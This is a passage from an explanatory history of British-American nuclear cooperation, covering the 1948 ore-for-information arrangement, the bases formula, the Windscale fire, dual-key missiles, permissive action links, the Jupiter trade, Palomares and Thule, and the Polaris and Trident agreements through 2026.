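| Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons of ore | Stayed in Britain | The United States could draw on it to cover a shortage |
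| British commercial use of atomic energy | On terms set by the President | No such restriction |
| Technical information | Very little after the McMahon Act | Nine listed areas, within each country's laws |

Lovett's officials called the arrangement a modus vivendi. The British and Canadians disliked the term because diplomats mostly used it for arrangements between adversaries who had to get along. The committee entered the terms in its minutes to avoid registering the arrangement with the United Nations, a method the Americans had rejected when Britain proposed it in April 1946. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that such an arrangement did not need the Senate's approval. This time, though, Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had seen the papers before the governments approved them.

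The nine areas included health and safety, the chemistry of extracting nuclear materials, the properties of reactor materials, and the design of power reactors fuelled with natural uranium, but not bomb design. Lovett assured the committee that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor", though he was speaking to legislators who suspected the opposite. The Policy Committee still had to approve each topic before any information could be shared. The Commission also planned for its representative on the subgroup handling the exchange to bring every proposed action to the Commissioners first.

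The first disputes came within months. In the spring of 1948 three American reactor specialists visited Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and learned that the planned British reactors were better suited to making plutonium than electricity. Lewis Strauss, one of the five Commissioners, then tried to block the exchange of information on reactor materials. Lovett saw no reason to stop it, since the Americans had assumed during the negotiations that Britain would work on weapons. The Commission approved the exchange in July over Strauss's dissent.

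Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist visiting Britain, planned another exchange there, about plutonium. Hickenlooper and McMahon were furious, and the Commission cancelled it. Arneson told Johnson that Smith hadn't started the discussion because he was in Scotland shooting grouse.

### Did Britain sell a right it could not enforce?

The consent right was probably unenforceable on its own. Roger Makins, a British diplomat, told Acheson as early as January 1947 that he saw no objection to cancelling it as part of a wider settlement. Still, it gave Britain some leverage, because American officials badly wanted it gone. Forrestal thought the main issue was whether it bound the United States, and Vandenberg would not accept even a duty to consult. But Britain needed American aid that winter, and the senators most offended by the clause had influence over that aid.

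The ore was worth much more than the consent clause. The Commission estimated that without British stocks and Britain's share of Congo production, American plants could run at only a fraction of capacity. Lovett told the senators that Britain had a strong bargaining position, partly because of its influence in Belgium and South Africa. The British negotiators seem to have understood this, and they gave up the consent clause far more easily than the ore. According to Lovett, they arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile, and went back to London midway through the talks to get new instructions.

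In return, Britain needed a change to the McMahon Act, because officials could promise only as much information as the law allowed. State Department planners had been willing to ask Congress for an amendment covering industrial uses, but Lilienthal resisted because he feared that a debate would reopen the question of civilian control over the Commission. Britain might have held out for an amendment, at the risk of a fight with Congress over aid. Accepting the deal was defensible, but its terms were lopsided because Britain committed itself to measurable quantities of ore, while the Americans could decide topic by topic how much to tell it. After several years of the arrangement, Arneson reported in a memorandum that British ore stocks had fallen to current operating needs and that Washington had been more restrictive with information than London would have liked.

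### American bombers on British bases

In July 1948, six months after Britain gave up its veto, the United States sent B-29 bombers to bases in England during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. This gave Britain new leverage, because Washington now needed British territory. It also gave Britain a new reason to want a say, because the bases would be targets in a war.

Truman told Attlee privately in 1950 that he intended to consult him before using atomic weapons, and later gave Churchill a similar assurance. The public commitment was narrower. In their communiqué of 9 January 1952, Truman and Churchill reaffirmed that using the bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time" (Truman Library, 1952). An article in The Spectator (1952) called the assurance hardly necessary, since Truman had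 already said as much to Attlee.

Read naturally, the formula commits the United States not to use the bases in an emergency unless Britain agrees, and commits Britain only to consider the question when it arises. Like the Quebec clause, it sets no deadline and does not specify who decides for each government. The reference to circumstances also lets a president under attack argue that there was no time to ask. The formula applies only to bases in Britain, so American bombers could start a nuclear war from elsewhere without breaching it, even though Soviet retaliation might still fall on Britain.

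Anthony Eden, Churchill's foreign secretary, tried to close that gap in March 1953. The National Security Archive's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953) is an American record of his talk with John Foster Dulles, the new Secretary of State. Eden asked for public confirmation of the bases formula and a private promise from President Eisenhower to consult Churchill before using atomic weapons anywhere. Dulles readily agreed to the first, and the State Department's text of the resulting communiqué confirms the "prior understanding". He referred the second to Eisenhower, but said any such promise would be personal and could not bind a successor. Eden accepted this and said Britain was not asking for a veto.

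Later British governments made stronger public claims about the bases formula. In 1983, with American cruise missiles about to arrive in England, Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that nobody would launch a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. The formula also covered conventional weapons, and in 1986 the Reagan administration asked her permission to fly F-111 bombers from English bases against Libya. She questioned the choice of targets before agreeing. American aircraft carriers also took part in the raid, so a British refusal would have made it smaller but might not have prevented it.

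The bases gave Britain more practical control than the Quebec clause had, because Britain could withdraw permission to use them and had its own police and soldiers there. In a nuclear crisis, however, it would have had to obstruct armed American crews within minutes. A prime minister could much more easily refuse a raid planned over several days.

### Graphite and the Windscale fire

Britain built its plutonium reactors without American plans. The two Windscale Piles, on the coast of north-west England, started up in 1950 and 1951. Their cores were made of graphite, which slows the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going. Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. If they slip back all at once, the graphite heats up suddenly. Operators can prevent this by annealing the core, or warming it periodically to release the energy in a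 controlled way. Engineers call the release of this energy a Wigner release, after Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb project.

Accounts conflict on what the British designers knew. Damn Interesting's *the windscale disaster*, a popular history, says nobody understood the effect during construction and that it became apparent only after two years, when core temperatures rose unexpectedly. Sci-Culture's *Learn how to use concept maps to make learning more fun*, a teaching resource, says the Americans had explained both the stored energy and the annealing. Neither source is strong evidence, but both could be partly right if the designers had heard of the effect but did not know how much energy would build up in their own reactors, or at what temperature it would be released.

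The cut-off had in any case left some channels open. The American specialists who visited Harwell in 1948 heard technical details of the planned reactors two years before the first pile started. Strauss tried to block the topic of reactor materials, which included moderators such as graphite. He had also worried that health and safety information could have military uses, while another Commissioner, Sumner Pike, thought that protecting workers mattered more. Both had a point, because how graphite behaves in a plutonium reactor is safety information that also helps a country make plutonium.

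Air cooled the piles, blowing through the graphite and up the chimneys at two tons a second, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) describes how Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, warned that a fire at the rear of a pile could ignite the uranium and release radioactive material from the chimney. He recommended filters, but nobody acted on his advice until late in construction, so builders had to fit them at the top of chimneys nearly 400 feet high. Engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies", but Hampshire credits them with preventing a far worse disaster.

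On 7 October 1957 operators began a Wigner release in Pile No. 1, and heated the core again the next morning. By 10 October temperatures were rising when they should have been falling. The operators turned on the fans to cool the core, but the air fed a fire that had probably been burning for two days. They tried carbon dioxide and then water, although water might have caused a hydrogen explosion. The fire went out only after they shut off the fans, and both piles closed permanently.

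Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, probably damaging a fuel cartridge, which then caught fire. But it found that the instruments were inadequate for a Wigner release and that the staff had no proper manual for one. It praised the staff's efforts to put out the fire.

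Historians and former staff have since argued about how much blame the operators deserve. The government's published account emphasised their errors of judgement. Lorna Arnold's history, *Windscale, 1957*, puts more weight on hurried design and political pressure for weapons material. The bookseller Powell's lists one of its chapters as "Causes: an Accident Waiting to Happen". Arnold's account is more convincing, since the operators had neither the instruments nor the instructions they needed.

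The American cut-off is harder to blame directly. The staff had already dealt with stored energy eight times by October 1957, judging by Arnold's chapter title "The Ninth Anneal". American blueprints might not have led Britain to build a different reactor either. Hampshire explains that the government rejected water cooling because a loss of water might force an evacuation and the site had too little land around it. American operating experience might still have led to better instruments and a safer procedure, so the cut-off is a plausible contributing cause.

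The cut-off also contributed to the fire by adding political pressure on the staff. In 1957 the Windscale piles were making tritium for a British hydrogen bomb, which ministers hoped would persuade Washington to share nuclear information again. Eisenhower and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were arranging to restore cooperation when the fire broke out, and they did so with the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. Macmillan feared that the criticisms in Penney's report on the fire would shake American confidence, so he published only a summary. The full report did not become public until January 1988.

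## Two keys and coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe

In 1958, the year Washington and London restored their nuclear cooperation, they also agreed to put American Thor missiles in England, with a launch key for each government. Officials called this a dual key because officers from both countries had to act before anyone could fire the weapon. Thor was an early case of nuclear sharing, in which the United States owns and guards the nuclear weapons and its NATO allies provide aircraft or missiles to deliver them.

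### Who owns, who guards and who decides

The United States first sent nuclear weapons to Europe in 1954 for its own forces. Allied forces got a role after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. That December, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed nuclear stockpiles for NATO (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). The United States would keep custody of the weapons, and only the president could order a launch, though he could delegate that authority to NATO's supreme commander, who has always been an American.

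American custody of the warheads continued even after they were mounted on allied launchers. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the usual sequence for slower weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles. In peacetime the warheads stayed in storage. In a crisis an American commander could let crews mount them on allied launchers, but an American custodian kept the arming plug, without which the warhead could not explode. The custodian inserted it only after receiving and checking an order to fire. Federal custodians also controlled the arming plugs at air-defence sites in the United States that state National Guard units ran, as late as 1969.

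The shared weapons in Europe today are B61 bombs carried by fighter aircraft. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, a nuclear mission requires explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of allied governments, and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. American custodians would then release and unlock the bombs, and the allied government would order its own pilots to take off.

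NATO works by consensus, so on paper any member of the group can block a NATO nuclear mission. But the rule covers only NATO's own missions. The US president could order an American submarine to strike the same target without consulting NATO.

### Thor and its two keys

Britain hosted 60 Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963, three at each of 20 Royal Air Force (RAF) sites. British crews operated them, and the United States kept ownership of the warheads. Under the 1958 agreement, the two governments would decide jointly on any launch. This resembled the 1952 formula for American bombers on British bases, but Britain now had a physical means of enforcing it.

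The British officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The missile could not launch if the British officer refused, and could at most deliver a warhead that would not explode if the American refused. Each government could therefore stop a nuclear launch on its own, which Britain had never been able to do under the Quebec Agreement.

Someone can steal a key, copy it or take it from its holder at gunpoint, and technicians who maintain a missile may learn how to bypass the switch. The American officer was on a British base among British crews, so his veto worked only as long as they respected it. The risk that they would override him was small in Britain, but the same risk was more serious in a country where the army might overthrow the government.

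Pentagon officials knew that American control of Thor was weak. According to the US Department of Defense history, removing a vital part of the warhead, as custodians did with slower weapons, would have delayed the launch too long and might have made the system less safe. American control at the last moment therefore depended on the agreement with Britain and the custodian's control of the launch. Officials argued that the two keys gave the governments joint control of the missile but left the United States in full possession of the warhead. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought this amounted to joint custody and wanted Congress to change the law before the arrangement went any further.

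The United States also controlled Thor's supplies. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the British that American support for the missiles would end in 1964, and the RAF retired them in 1963. When American cruise missiles came to England in 1983, Margaret Thatcher's government could have had a dual key by buying the missiles, but it declined because of the cost and preferred to rely on the 1952 formula.

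### A congressional tour finds "token custody"

By 1960 allied aircraft were carrying American bombs and stood ready to take off within minutes. American law still forbade giving nuclear weapons to another country, so the Joint Committee wanted to know when a bomb on an allied aircraft left American possession. Anderson thought this happened as soon as crews attached the bomb, while Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, thought it happened when the aircraft took off. The Pentagon and the State Department insisted that the president could let armed allied aircraft take off if an attack was imminent.

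Holifield led a group to Europe that November and December to visit 15 nuclear installations in eight countries. The Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew went as a consultant. He later recalled fighter-bombers with German markings, loaded with American bombs, and a single young American soldier guarding them with a rifle. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield said the group had found "just a token custody on our part". One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

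A lone sentry could not have stopped a determined squadron, whatever the visiting congressmen had expected to find. Some State Department officials felt that the congressmen had found what they went looking for, which may be true, since several of them had complained about loose custody for months. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a task force under General Earle Partridge reached a milder version of the congressmen's conclusion. It judged the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing those assigned to allied forces, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

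Agnew suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control, to guard against what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". The weapons laboratories soon had a working version, the permissive action link (PAL).

### From guards to codes

Jerome Wiesner's memorandum, attached to Kennedy's June 1962 White House order for the locks, lists four things they might do.

| Aim | What Wiesner expected of the 1962 locks |
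|---|---|
| Stop one deranged individual | "Probably decisive" protection, on top of existing safeguards |
| Meet legal and political requirements for American control | Outside his technical review |
| Stop American or allied troops firing without orders in a crisis | A certain deterrent |
| Stop an organised group or a foreign power using a captured weapon | No full protection unless the weapon could destroy itself |

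The equipment would vary by weapon. Longer-range missile warheads and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that opened only when someone entered a preset number. Some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no equipment to propose for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to carry near the front.

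He gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered only Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would have taken until June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest, which included weapons for American forces, would take until August 1964, and would cost about $23 million in total.

Kennedy's order went further than Holifield had wanted. Holifield thought that locks made sense where allies could get at the weapons, but might cause needless delay on American ships. General Lyman Lemnitzer, soon to become NATO's supreme commander, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an enemy might destroy the headquarters that held the codes and leave American troops with weapons they could not fire. Kennedy's broader order had some merit, because Americans could also fire without permission, and locking only allied weapons would have shown the allies that Washington distrusted them.

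If a weapon is protected only by a guard or a key, whoever wins a struggle at the base controls it. A permissive action link (PAL) gives control to whoever holds the code, who may be thousands of miles away, so capturing the sentry helps little. The code's length and the lock's response to wrong guesses then become important. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would find it within 28 hours. Later PALs used longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses. Ten guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

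PALs took away the host's practical ability to use a weapon without American permission, an ability it was never supposed to have. The host kept its veto, since it could still keep its pilots on the ground. The weapons also still needed guards, because a thief with enough time and skill might take one apart and reuse the material.

An attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 showed why the locks were useful. Some of the plotters operated from Incirlik, an air base where the United States was widely believed to store about 50 B61 bombs. The Turkish government cut the base's power for several days and arrested its Turkish commander. Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs, but if anyone had, the locks would have delayed their use.

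### The Jupiter bargain

The United States also placed dual-key Jupiter missiles, similar to Thor, in Italy (30) and Turkey (15). The Turkish missiles became operational in 1962, although Holifield's group had recommended dropping them and relying on missile submarines.

The new locks were not yet in place when Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. He worried that if the Soviets attacked the Jupiters, somebody in Turkey might fire one without waiting for his order. The Joint Chiefs instructed the American custodians to destroy the weapons or make them inoperable if anyone tried to launch them without presidential authority. This crude off-switch depended on a few Americans being willing to sabotage weapons in front of their Turkish colleagues.

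Kennedy then used the missiles to bargain with Moscow. On 27 October his brother Robert, the Attorney General, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. Only a few of Kennedy's advisers knew about the promise, and the Turkish government did not. Kennedy also decided to withdraw the Jupiters in Italy without the Italian government's knowledge of the deal.

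Over the winter American officials persuaded Italy and Turkey to give up the missiles, arguing that they were obsolete and that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would protect both countries better. The military argument was good, since the Jupiters stood above ground and took time to fuel. Italy and Turkey formally agreed without knowing that Washington had already promised Moscow it would remove the missiles, which were gone by the end of April 1963. The bargain didn't become widely known until the late 1980s.

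Turkey could use its key to stop a launch but not to keep the missiles, because they were useless without American warheads. The trade may still have been justified, since it helped end a crisis that might have killed millions of people in Turkey and elsewhere, and asking Ankara first could have made the trade impossible. But it gave European governments good reason to doubt that Washington would consult them in a future crisis.

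### The fleet with too many vetoes

American officials had another reason to offer allies a larger nuclear role. Lemnitzer told Congress that the United States could refuse to sell an ally nuclear-capable missiles, but an ally that already had some might one day ask Britain or France for warheads. Officials usually worried about West Germany. In 1963 Washington promoted a Multilateral Force of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The members would jointly own and pay for the fleet, and each ship's crew would come from several countries.

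An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew from seven countries in 1964 and 1965 without serious trouble. But the problem was who would decide to fire. Under the main proposals, the United States and the other major participants all had to consent to a launch. If five governments each approved a justified launch 80% of the time, independently of one another, all five would agree only about a third of the time. An enemy might reasonably bet that at least one would refuse.

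The vetoes were also a bad deal for the Europeans, who would pay for much of a fleet that could not fire without American consent and would have no veto over the thousands of American weapons outside it. Some American officials hinted that the United States might give up its veto if Europe became politically united. That prospect made the scheme more attractive to West Germany but alarmed the Soviet Union, and Congress would probably have refused to give up the veto.

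France rejected the fleet. Britain was lukewarm and in 1964 proposed a different force, built partly around its own submarines and bombers. That December, President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet. West Germany was the only large European ally that had really wanted it, and a mainly American and German force would have increased the fears it was supposed to calm.

### What allies got instead

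NATO had already adopted a more modest approach at a meeting in Athens in May 1962. Under the Athens guidelines, the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed. Allies could expect hardly any consultation after a Soviet nuclear attack, somewhat more during a full-scale conventional invasion, and the most in a smaller conflict. As with the 1952 formula for British bases, the government with the weapon would judge whether there was time.

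The Nuclear Planning Group followed in 1966, giving non-nuclear allies a regular part in discussing targets, weapons and plans before any crisis. Under NATO guidelines from 1969, the views of some countries should carry special weight, including countries whose territory or delivery systems NATO would use. Every ally except France now belongs to the group, according to NATO.

Supporters of consultation point out that governments make most nuclear decisions slowly, in peacetime, when they choose what to build, where to put it and what to plan for. Allies have real influence over these decisions. In the late 1970s a subgroup of the Nuclear Planning Group worked out much of the plan to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering Moscow talks on limiting them, and NATO adopted the plan in 1979. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended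 nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) credits nuclear sharing with helping to dissuade allies from building their own bombs. That is hard to prove, because the allies also had American troops on their soil and faced pressure from Washington, but West Germany's decision to stay non-nuclear fits the claim.

Sceptics reply that none of this restrains a president in a crisis. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces around the world, including those in Europe, on higher alert and told its allies afterwards. The Nuclear Planning Group has never had to approve a real nuclear strike, so nobody knows whether more than 30 governments could agree in time, or whether a president would wait for them.

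The sceptics are probably right about use, since no ally can make the United States fire or stop it from firing with its own forces. A host with its own nuclear-capable aircraft can refuse to fly them, but this gives it a veto over only a small part of the American arsenal. The sceptics are probably wrong about planning, because members of the group influence which weapons are in Europe and what they are for.

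Hosts can also leave. Canada took part in NATO's nuclear mission from 1963 to 1984. Greece took part from 1960 until 2001, when it retired its last nuclear-capable attack aircraft and did not adapt its newer F-16s for the role, according to ORG, a British research group. Taking part is voluntary. Bell (2022) counts 11 allies with both the equipment and the eligibility for a nuclear role, while NATO listed seven that contributed aircraft that year.

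The arrangement also rests on a disputed reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which non-nuclear states promise not to accept nuclear weapons or control over them. American officials argued that no transfer occurs until a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. NATO adds that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the wording so that it would not prohibit sharing. Critics answer that training a non-nuclear country's pilots to drop nuclear bombs defeats the treaty's purpose, even if the bombs stay locked up in peacetime.

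### Palomares and Thule

PALs do not protect against the effects of a bomber crash. Lightning strikes in Italy showed a similar limit. Lightning hit Jupiter missiles there four times in 1961 and 1962, and twice partly armed their warheads. The two worst accidents on allied soil involved American bombers on airborne alert with American crews, so no ally had a key to the weapons.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling tanker above Palomares, a farming village in southern Spain, killing seven airmen. Three bombs fell on land. The conventional explosives in two of them blew up and scattered plutonium over fields and houses, but neither produced a nuclear explosion. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover it. American officials waited until March to admit publicly that a bomb was missing.

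The United States carried out most of the clean-up, shipping about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to South Carolina. It paid roughly $700,000 to settle some 500 local claims and helped pay for decades of Spanish monitoring. But it left some contaminated soil behind, which was still there in 2015 when the two governments signed a statement of intent to negotiate its removal. General Franco's government had let American bombers refuel over Spain and apparently knew in general terms what they carried, but the villagers did not know. Spain then banned flights carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace, a consent right it could have insisted on earlier.

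Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard another B-52 near Thule, an American base in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice, and six of the seven crew survived. The conventional explosives in its four bombs again went off and spread plutonium. Denmark insisted on a thorough clean-up, and American airmen and Danish workers collected thousands of tons of contaminated ice and debris for shipment to the United States.

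The Danish public had believed since 1957 that their country allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime. In 1995 it emerged that H. C. Hansen, the prime minister in 1957, had privately told the American ambassador that he had no comment on possible deployments in Greenland. Washington took this as permission. Hansen had the right to refuse but chose not to, and he hid that choice from the people who would live with the consequences. The Danish government later paid about 1,700 Thule workers 50,000 kroner each.

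The United States ended airborne nuclear alert after Thule. It had tested the bombs, could have stopped the flights and paid for most of the immediate clean-up at both sites, so the country with control also bore much of the cost. The duty to warn local people was not met, because secrecy, which host governments had helped to maintain, kept them from knowing there was any danger. Responsibility for long-term health was also slow to settle. Congress did not make it easier for American veterans of the two clean-ups to claim for radiation illnesses until 2022.

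### Nuclear sharing in 2026

In January 2026 the United States had about 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly Britain, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The bombs' guided tails make them more accurate than earlier versions, so they can destroy the same target with a smaller explosion and less fallout. The F-35A is replacing older fighters in the nuclear role in most host countries. An ally that flies it also depends on the United States for software and spare parts, which gives Washington another way to stop a mission besides withholding the code.

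Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission. It has its own nuclear missiles on submarines, but the RAF has had no nuclear bombs since 1998, and its new aircraft would carry American ones. A British prime minister could refuse to send the aircraft but could not use the bombs without the US president's approval. Bowen argues in *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* for a second nuclear system under British control. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* instead recommends buying two more squadrons of F-35As. This is partly because the NATO role would rebuild skills that Britain would need if it later made smaller nuclear weapons of its own.

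Britain expects no new F-35s this decade, according to *UK claims "expanding" F-35 fleet but no new fighters until 2030s* (Thomas, 2026). Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* (2026) reports that Britain was still working out how many it needs and how to refuel them. The RAF's tankers can't refuel the F-35A in flight, so longer missions would need an ally's tankers as well as an ally's bombs.

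American aircraft may take on a nuclear role in Britain sooner. The United States removed about 100 older B61s from the RAF base at Lakenheath between 2004 and 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) shows satellite images of new security fencing around 22 aircraft shelters there, each with an underground vault for bombs. The fencing is unfinished, so it is doubtful that bombs have arrived. Any bombs there would be for American aircraft, and Britain would have no key and would have to rely on the 1952 formula.

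The wider European argument is about whether an American president would use these weapons at all. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls the Cold War question of whether Washington would risk an American city to save a European one. Recent events have made that question more pressing. Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, note that in October 2026 the Trump administration suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warning of ballistic missiles, and they warn that further American disengagement could undermine the nuclear guarantee. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine is not a NATO member and has no such guarantee, but allies can see how quickly Washington may withdraw help they depend on.

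Polish officials have said they would like to host American bombs, which would tie Poland more closely to an American decision. France and Britain agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and set up a joint steering group. German troops were due to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time in 2026, according to RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*. *Europeanising NATO* (Ellison and Tielemans, 2026) argues that Europe has the weapons it needs but lacks a centre of its own for managing the nuclear relationship with Moscow. The French president would still decide alone whether to use French weapons. A German government that turned from Washington to Paris would therefore rely on a closer ally with a much smaller arsenal, and would still have no power to order a launch.

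## Britain's Polaris and Trident missiles

A British prime minister can order the Royal Navy's submarines to fire their Trident missiles without American approval. An American officer held a second key for the earlier Thor missiles, but none holds one for Trident. The United States instead has influence because it builds and services the missiles.

### What the 1958 agreement restored

Eisenhower could not share weapon designs with Britain until Congress amended the McMahon Act. Two events in the autumn of 1957 made the amendment easier to pass. After Sputnik, the Soviet Union seemed to be catching up, and in November Britain tested a hydrogen bomb that worked properly, so American secrecy was no longer keeping the weapon from Britain. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own bombs, a condition only Britain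 met.

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. Its text, the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), provides for sharing classified information that would improve the other side's weapon design and manufacture, but rules out any transfer of complete weapons. The United States also agreed to sell Britain one submarine reactor, with fuel for ten years. A 1959 amendment extended the agreement to nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts.

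The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement was far better for Britain than the 1945 promise of "full and effective cooperation", because Congress had approved it and the text listed what the partners would share. But under Article I, each government shares something only if it decides that doing so will help its own security without unreasonable risk. The United States can therefore refuse a particular request without breaking the agreement.

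Nonpro Archive's *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024) reproduces an internal memo by an air commodore on the British defence chief's staff. He wrote that when Britain paused nuclear testing in the 1960s, the Americans withdrew support on everything except basic technology. They restored it after Britain resumed testing and showed that it could finish the warhead for Chevaline, an upgrade to its Polaris missiles, on its own. He called this "the key to unlock the nuclear aspects of the US Trident system". If he was right, an ally that lets its own skills lapse because a partner is helping may lose the help as well.

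### Making the agreement permanent

Unlike the articles on information, the 1959 provisions on materials and parts had an expiry date, so the two governments had to keep renewing them. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) counts ten amendments in all. The latest, signed in July 2024, deleted the words "prior to December 31, 2024" from those provisions. It took effect on 14 November, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Without it, the authority to transfer materials would have lapsed twenty days before a new American president took office.

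In the White House's *Amendment to the Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (2024), President Biden told Congress that every provision was now indefinite. The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (2024) keeps the old paragraph on duration, which still lets either side end the exchange of information at five-year intervals, on a year's notice. Counting from August 1958, the next such date is in August 2028. Neither side can end the rest of the agreement alone, but the United States has to supply enriched uranium only in amounts and on terms "as may be agreed", so it could refuse supply by not agreeing to them. The amendment also requires the partners to settle disagreements by consultation, with no court or arbitrator.

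Seven members of Parliament asked for a debate on whether the extension broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. Campaigners quoted in London CND's *Mutual Defence Agreement becomes a permanent nuclear pact* objected that Parliament was losing what little oversight it had. They had a point, since regular renewals had given legislators in both countries a chance to ask questions. British ministers, however, were probably glad that Washington would no longer have a regular chance to ask for something in return for renewal.

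### Skybolt

Britain had its own warheads by the late 1950s but struggled to afford a modern way of delivering them. In 1960 Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile, because its fixed launch sites would be too easy to destroy. The government arranged instead to buy Skybolt, an American missile still in development, which Britain's V-bombers could launch from a safe distance.

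Skybolt's first test flights failed and its costs rose. In late 1962 McNamara decided that the United States could do without it because it had other missiles, including Polaris, but Britain had nothing else. Kennedy met Macmillan in Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, the communiqué from the meeting, records that Kennedy offered to continue Skybolt as a joint project, with each country paying half the remaining development cost. Macmillan declined because nobody could tell him when the missile would be ready, what it would cost or whether it would work. He also refused Hound Dog, an older American missile, on technical grounds.

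Britain had no right to be asked before the United States cancelled the programme. McNamara was cutting a troubled programme from his own budget, which explains the decision without assuming that he wanted to disarm an ally. Some American officials did dislike small national nuclear forces and would not have regretted the loss of Britain's. For Britain, the effect was much the same as a deliberate cut-off, and it had scrapped its fallback two years earlier.

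### The Nassau bargain

Macmillan wanted Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire underwater. Kennedy's advisers worried that selling it to Britain would annoy other allies and undermine their plans for a shared NATO fleet. But Macmillan's government might have fallen if he had gone home without a deal, and Britain was already hosting American Polaris submarines in Scotland.

Kennedy agreed to supply the missiles "on a continuing basis", while Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. In return, Britain would assign its force to NATO and target it according to NATO plans. Macmillan added an exception for cases where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake".

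The exception leaves the decision entirely to Britain, which need not consult anybody or show that its interests really are supreme. The 1952 formula for American bombers on British bases had been just as vague, but this time the vagueness helped Britain. British crews would have the missiles, and a prime minister who decided to fire them would be unlikely to wait for a ruling on the communiqué.

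Kennedy offered France similar terms. President de Gaulle refused them, and France built its own missiles, which took longer and cost much more. In January 1963 he also vetoed Britain's application to join the European Common Market, partly because he thought Britain was too close to the United States.

### The sales agreement

The UK government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) turned the bargain into a treaty. It obliges the United States to supply missiles, guidance, launchers, fire control (the computers that prepare a missile for launch), navigation systems and spare parts, in whatever quantities Britain "may from time to time require". American factories would make the British missiles on the same production lines as the US Navy's and to the same standard. Britain would pay the normal price plus 5% towards research and development. Britain may not pass the missiles, or information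 about them, to any third country without American consent.

The agreement has no clause allowing either side to terminate it, so Britain got stronger terms than buyers get in an ordinary American arms sale. The air commodore thought in 1987 that the terms were as tight as Britain could reasonably expect. But he warned that an American administration could still end the cooperation if it judged its own interests to be at risk. Britain would have a good legal complaint if that happened, but it would still be left without missiles.

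In 1980 the two governments extended the agreement to Trident, the successor to Polaris. Britain first chose Trident I, but the US Navy was moving to the larger Trident II, and Britain switched to avoid maintaining a missile that its supplier had retired. The UK government's *Acquisition by the United Kingdom of the Trident II Weapon System* (1983) put Britain's share of development costs at $116 million in 1982 dollars. This was a tiny fraction of the total, and no European programme could have offered a missile for so little.

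### Who controls each part

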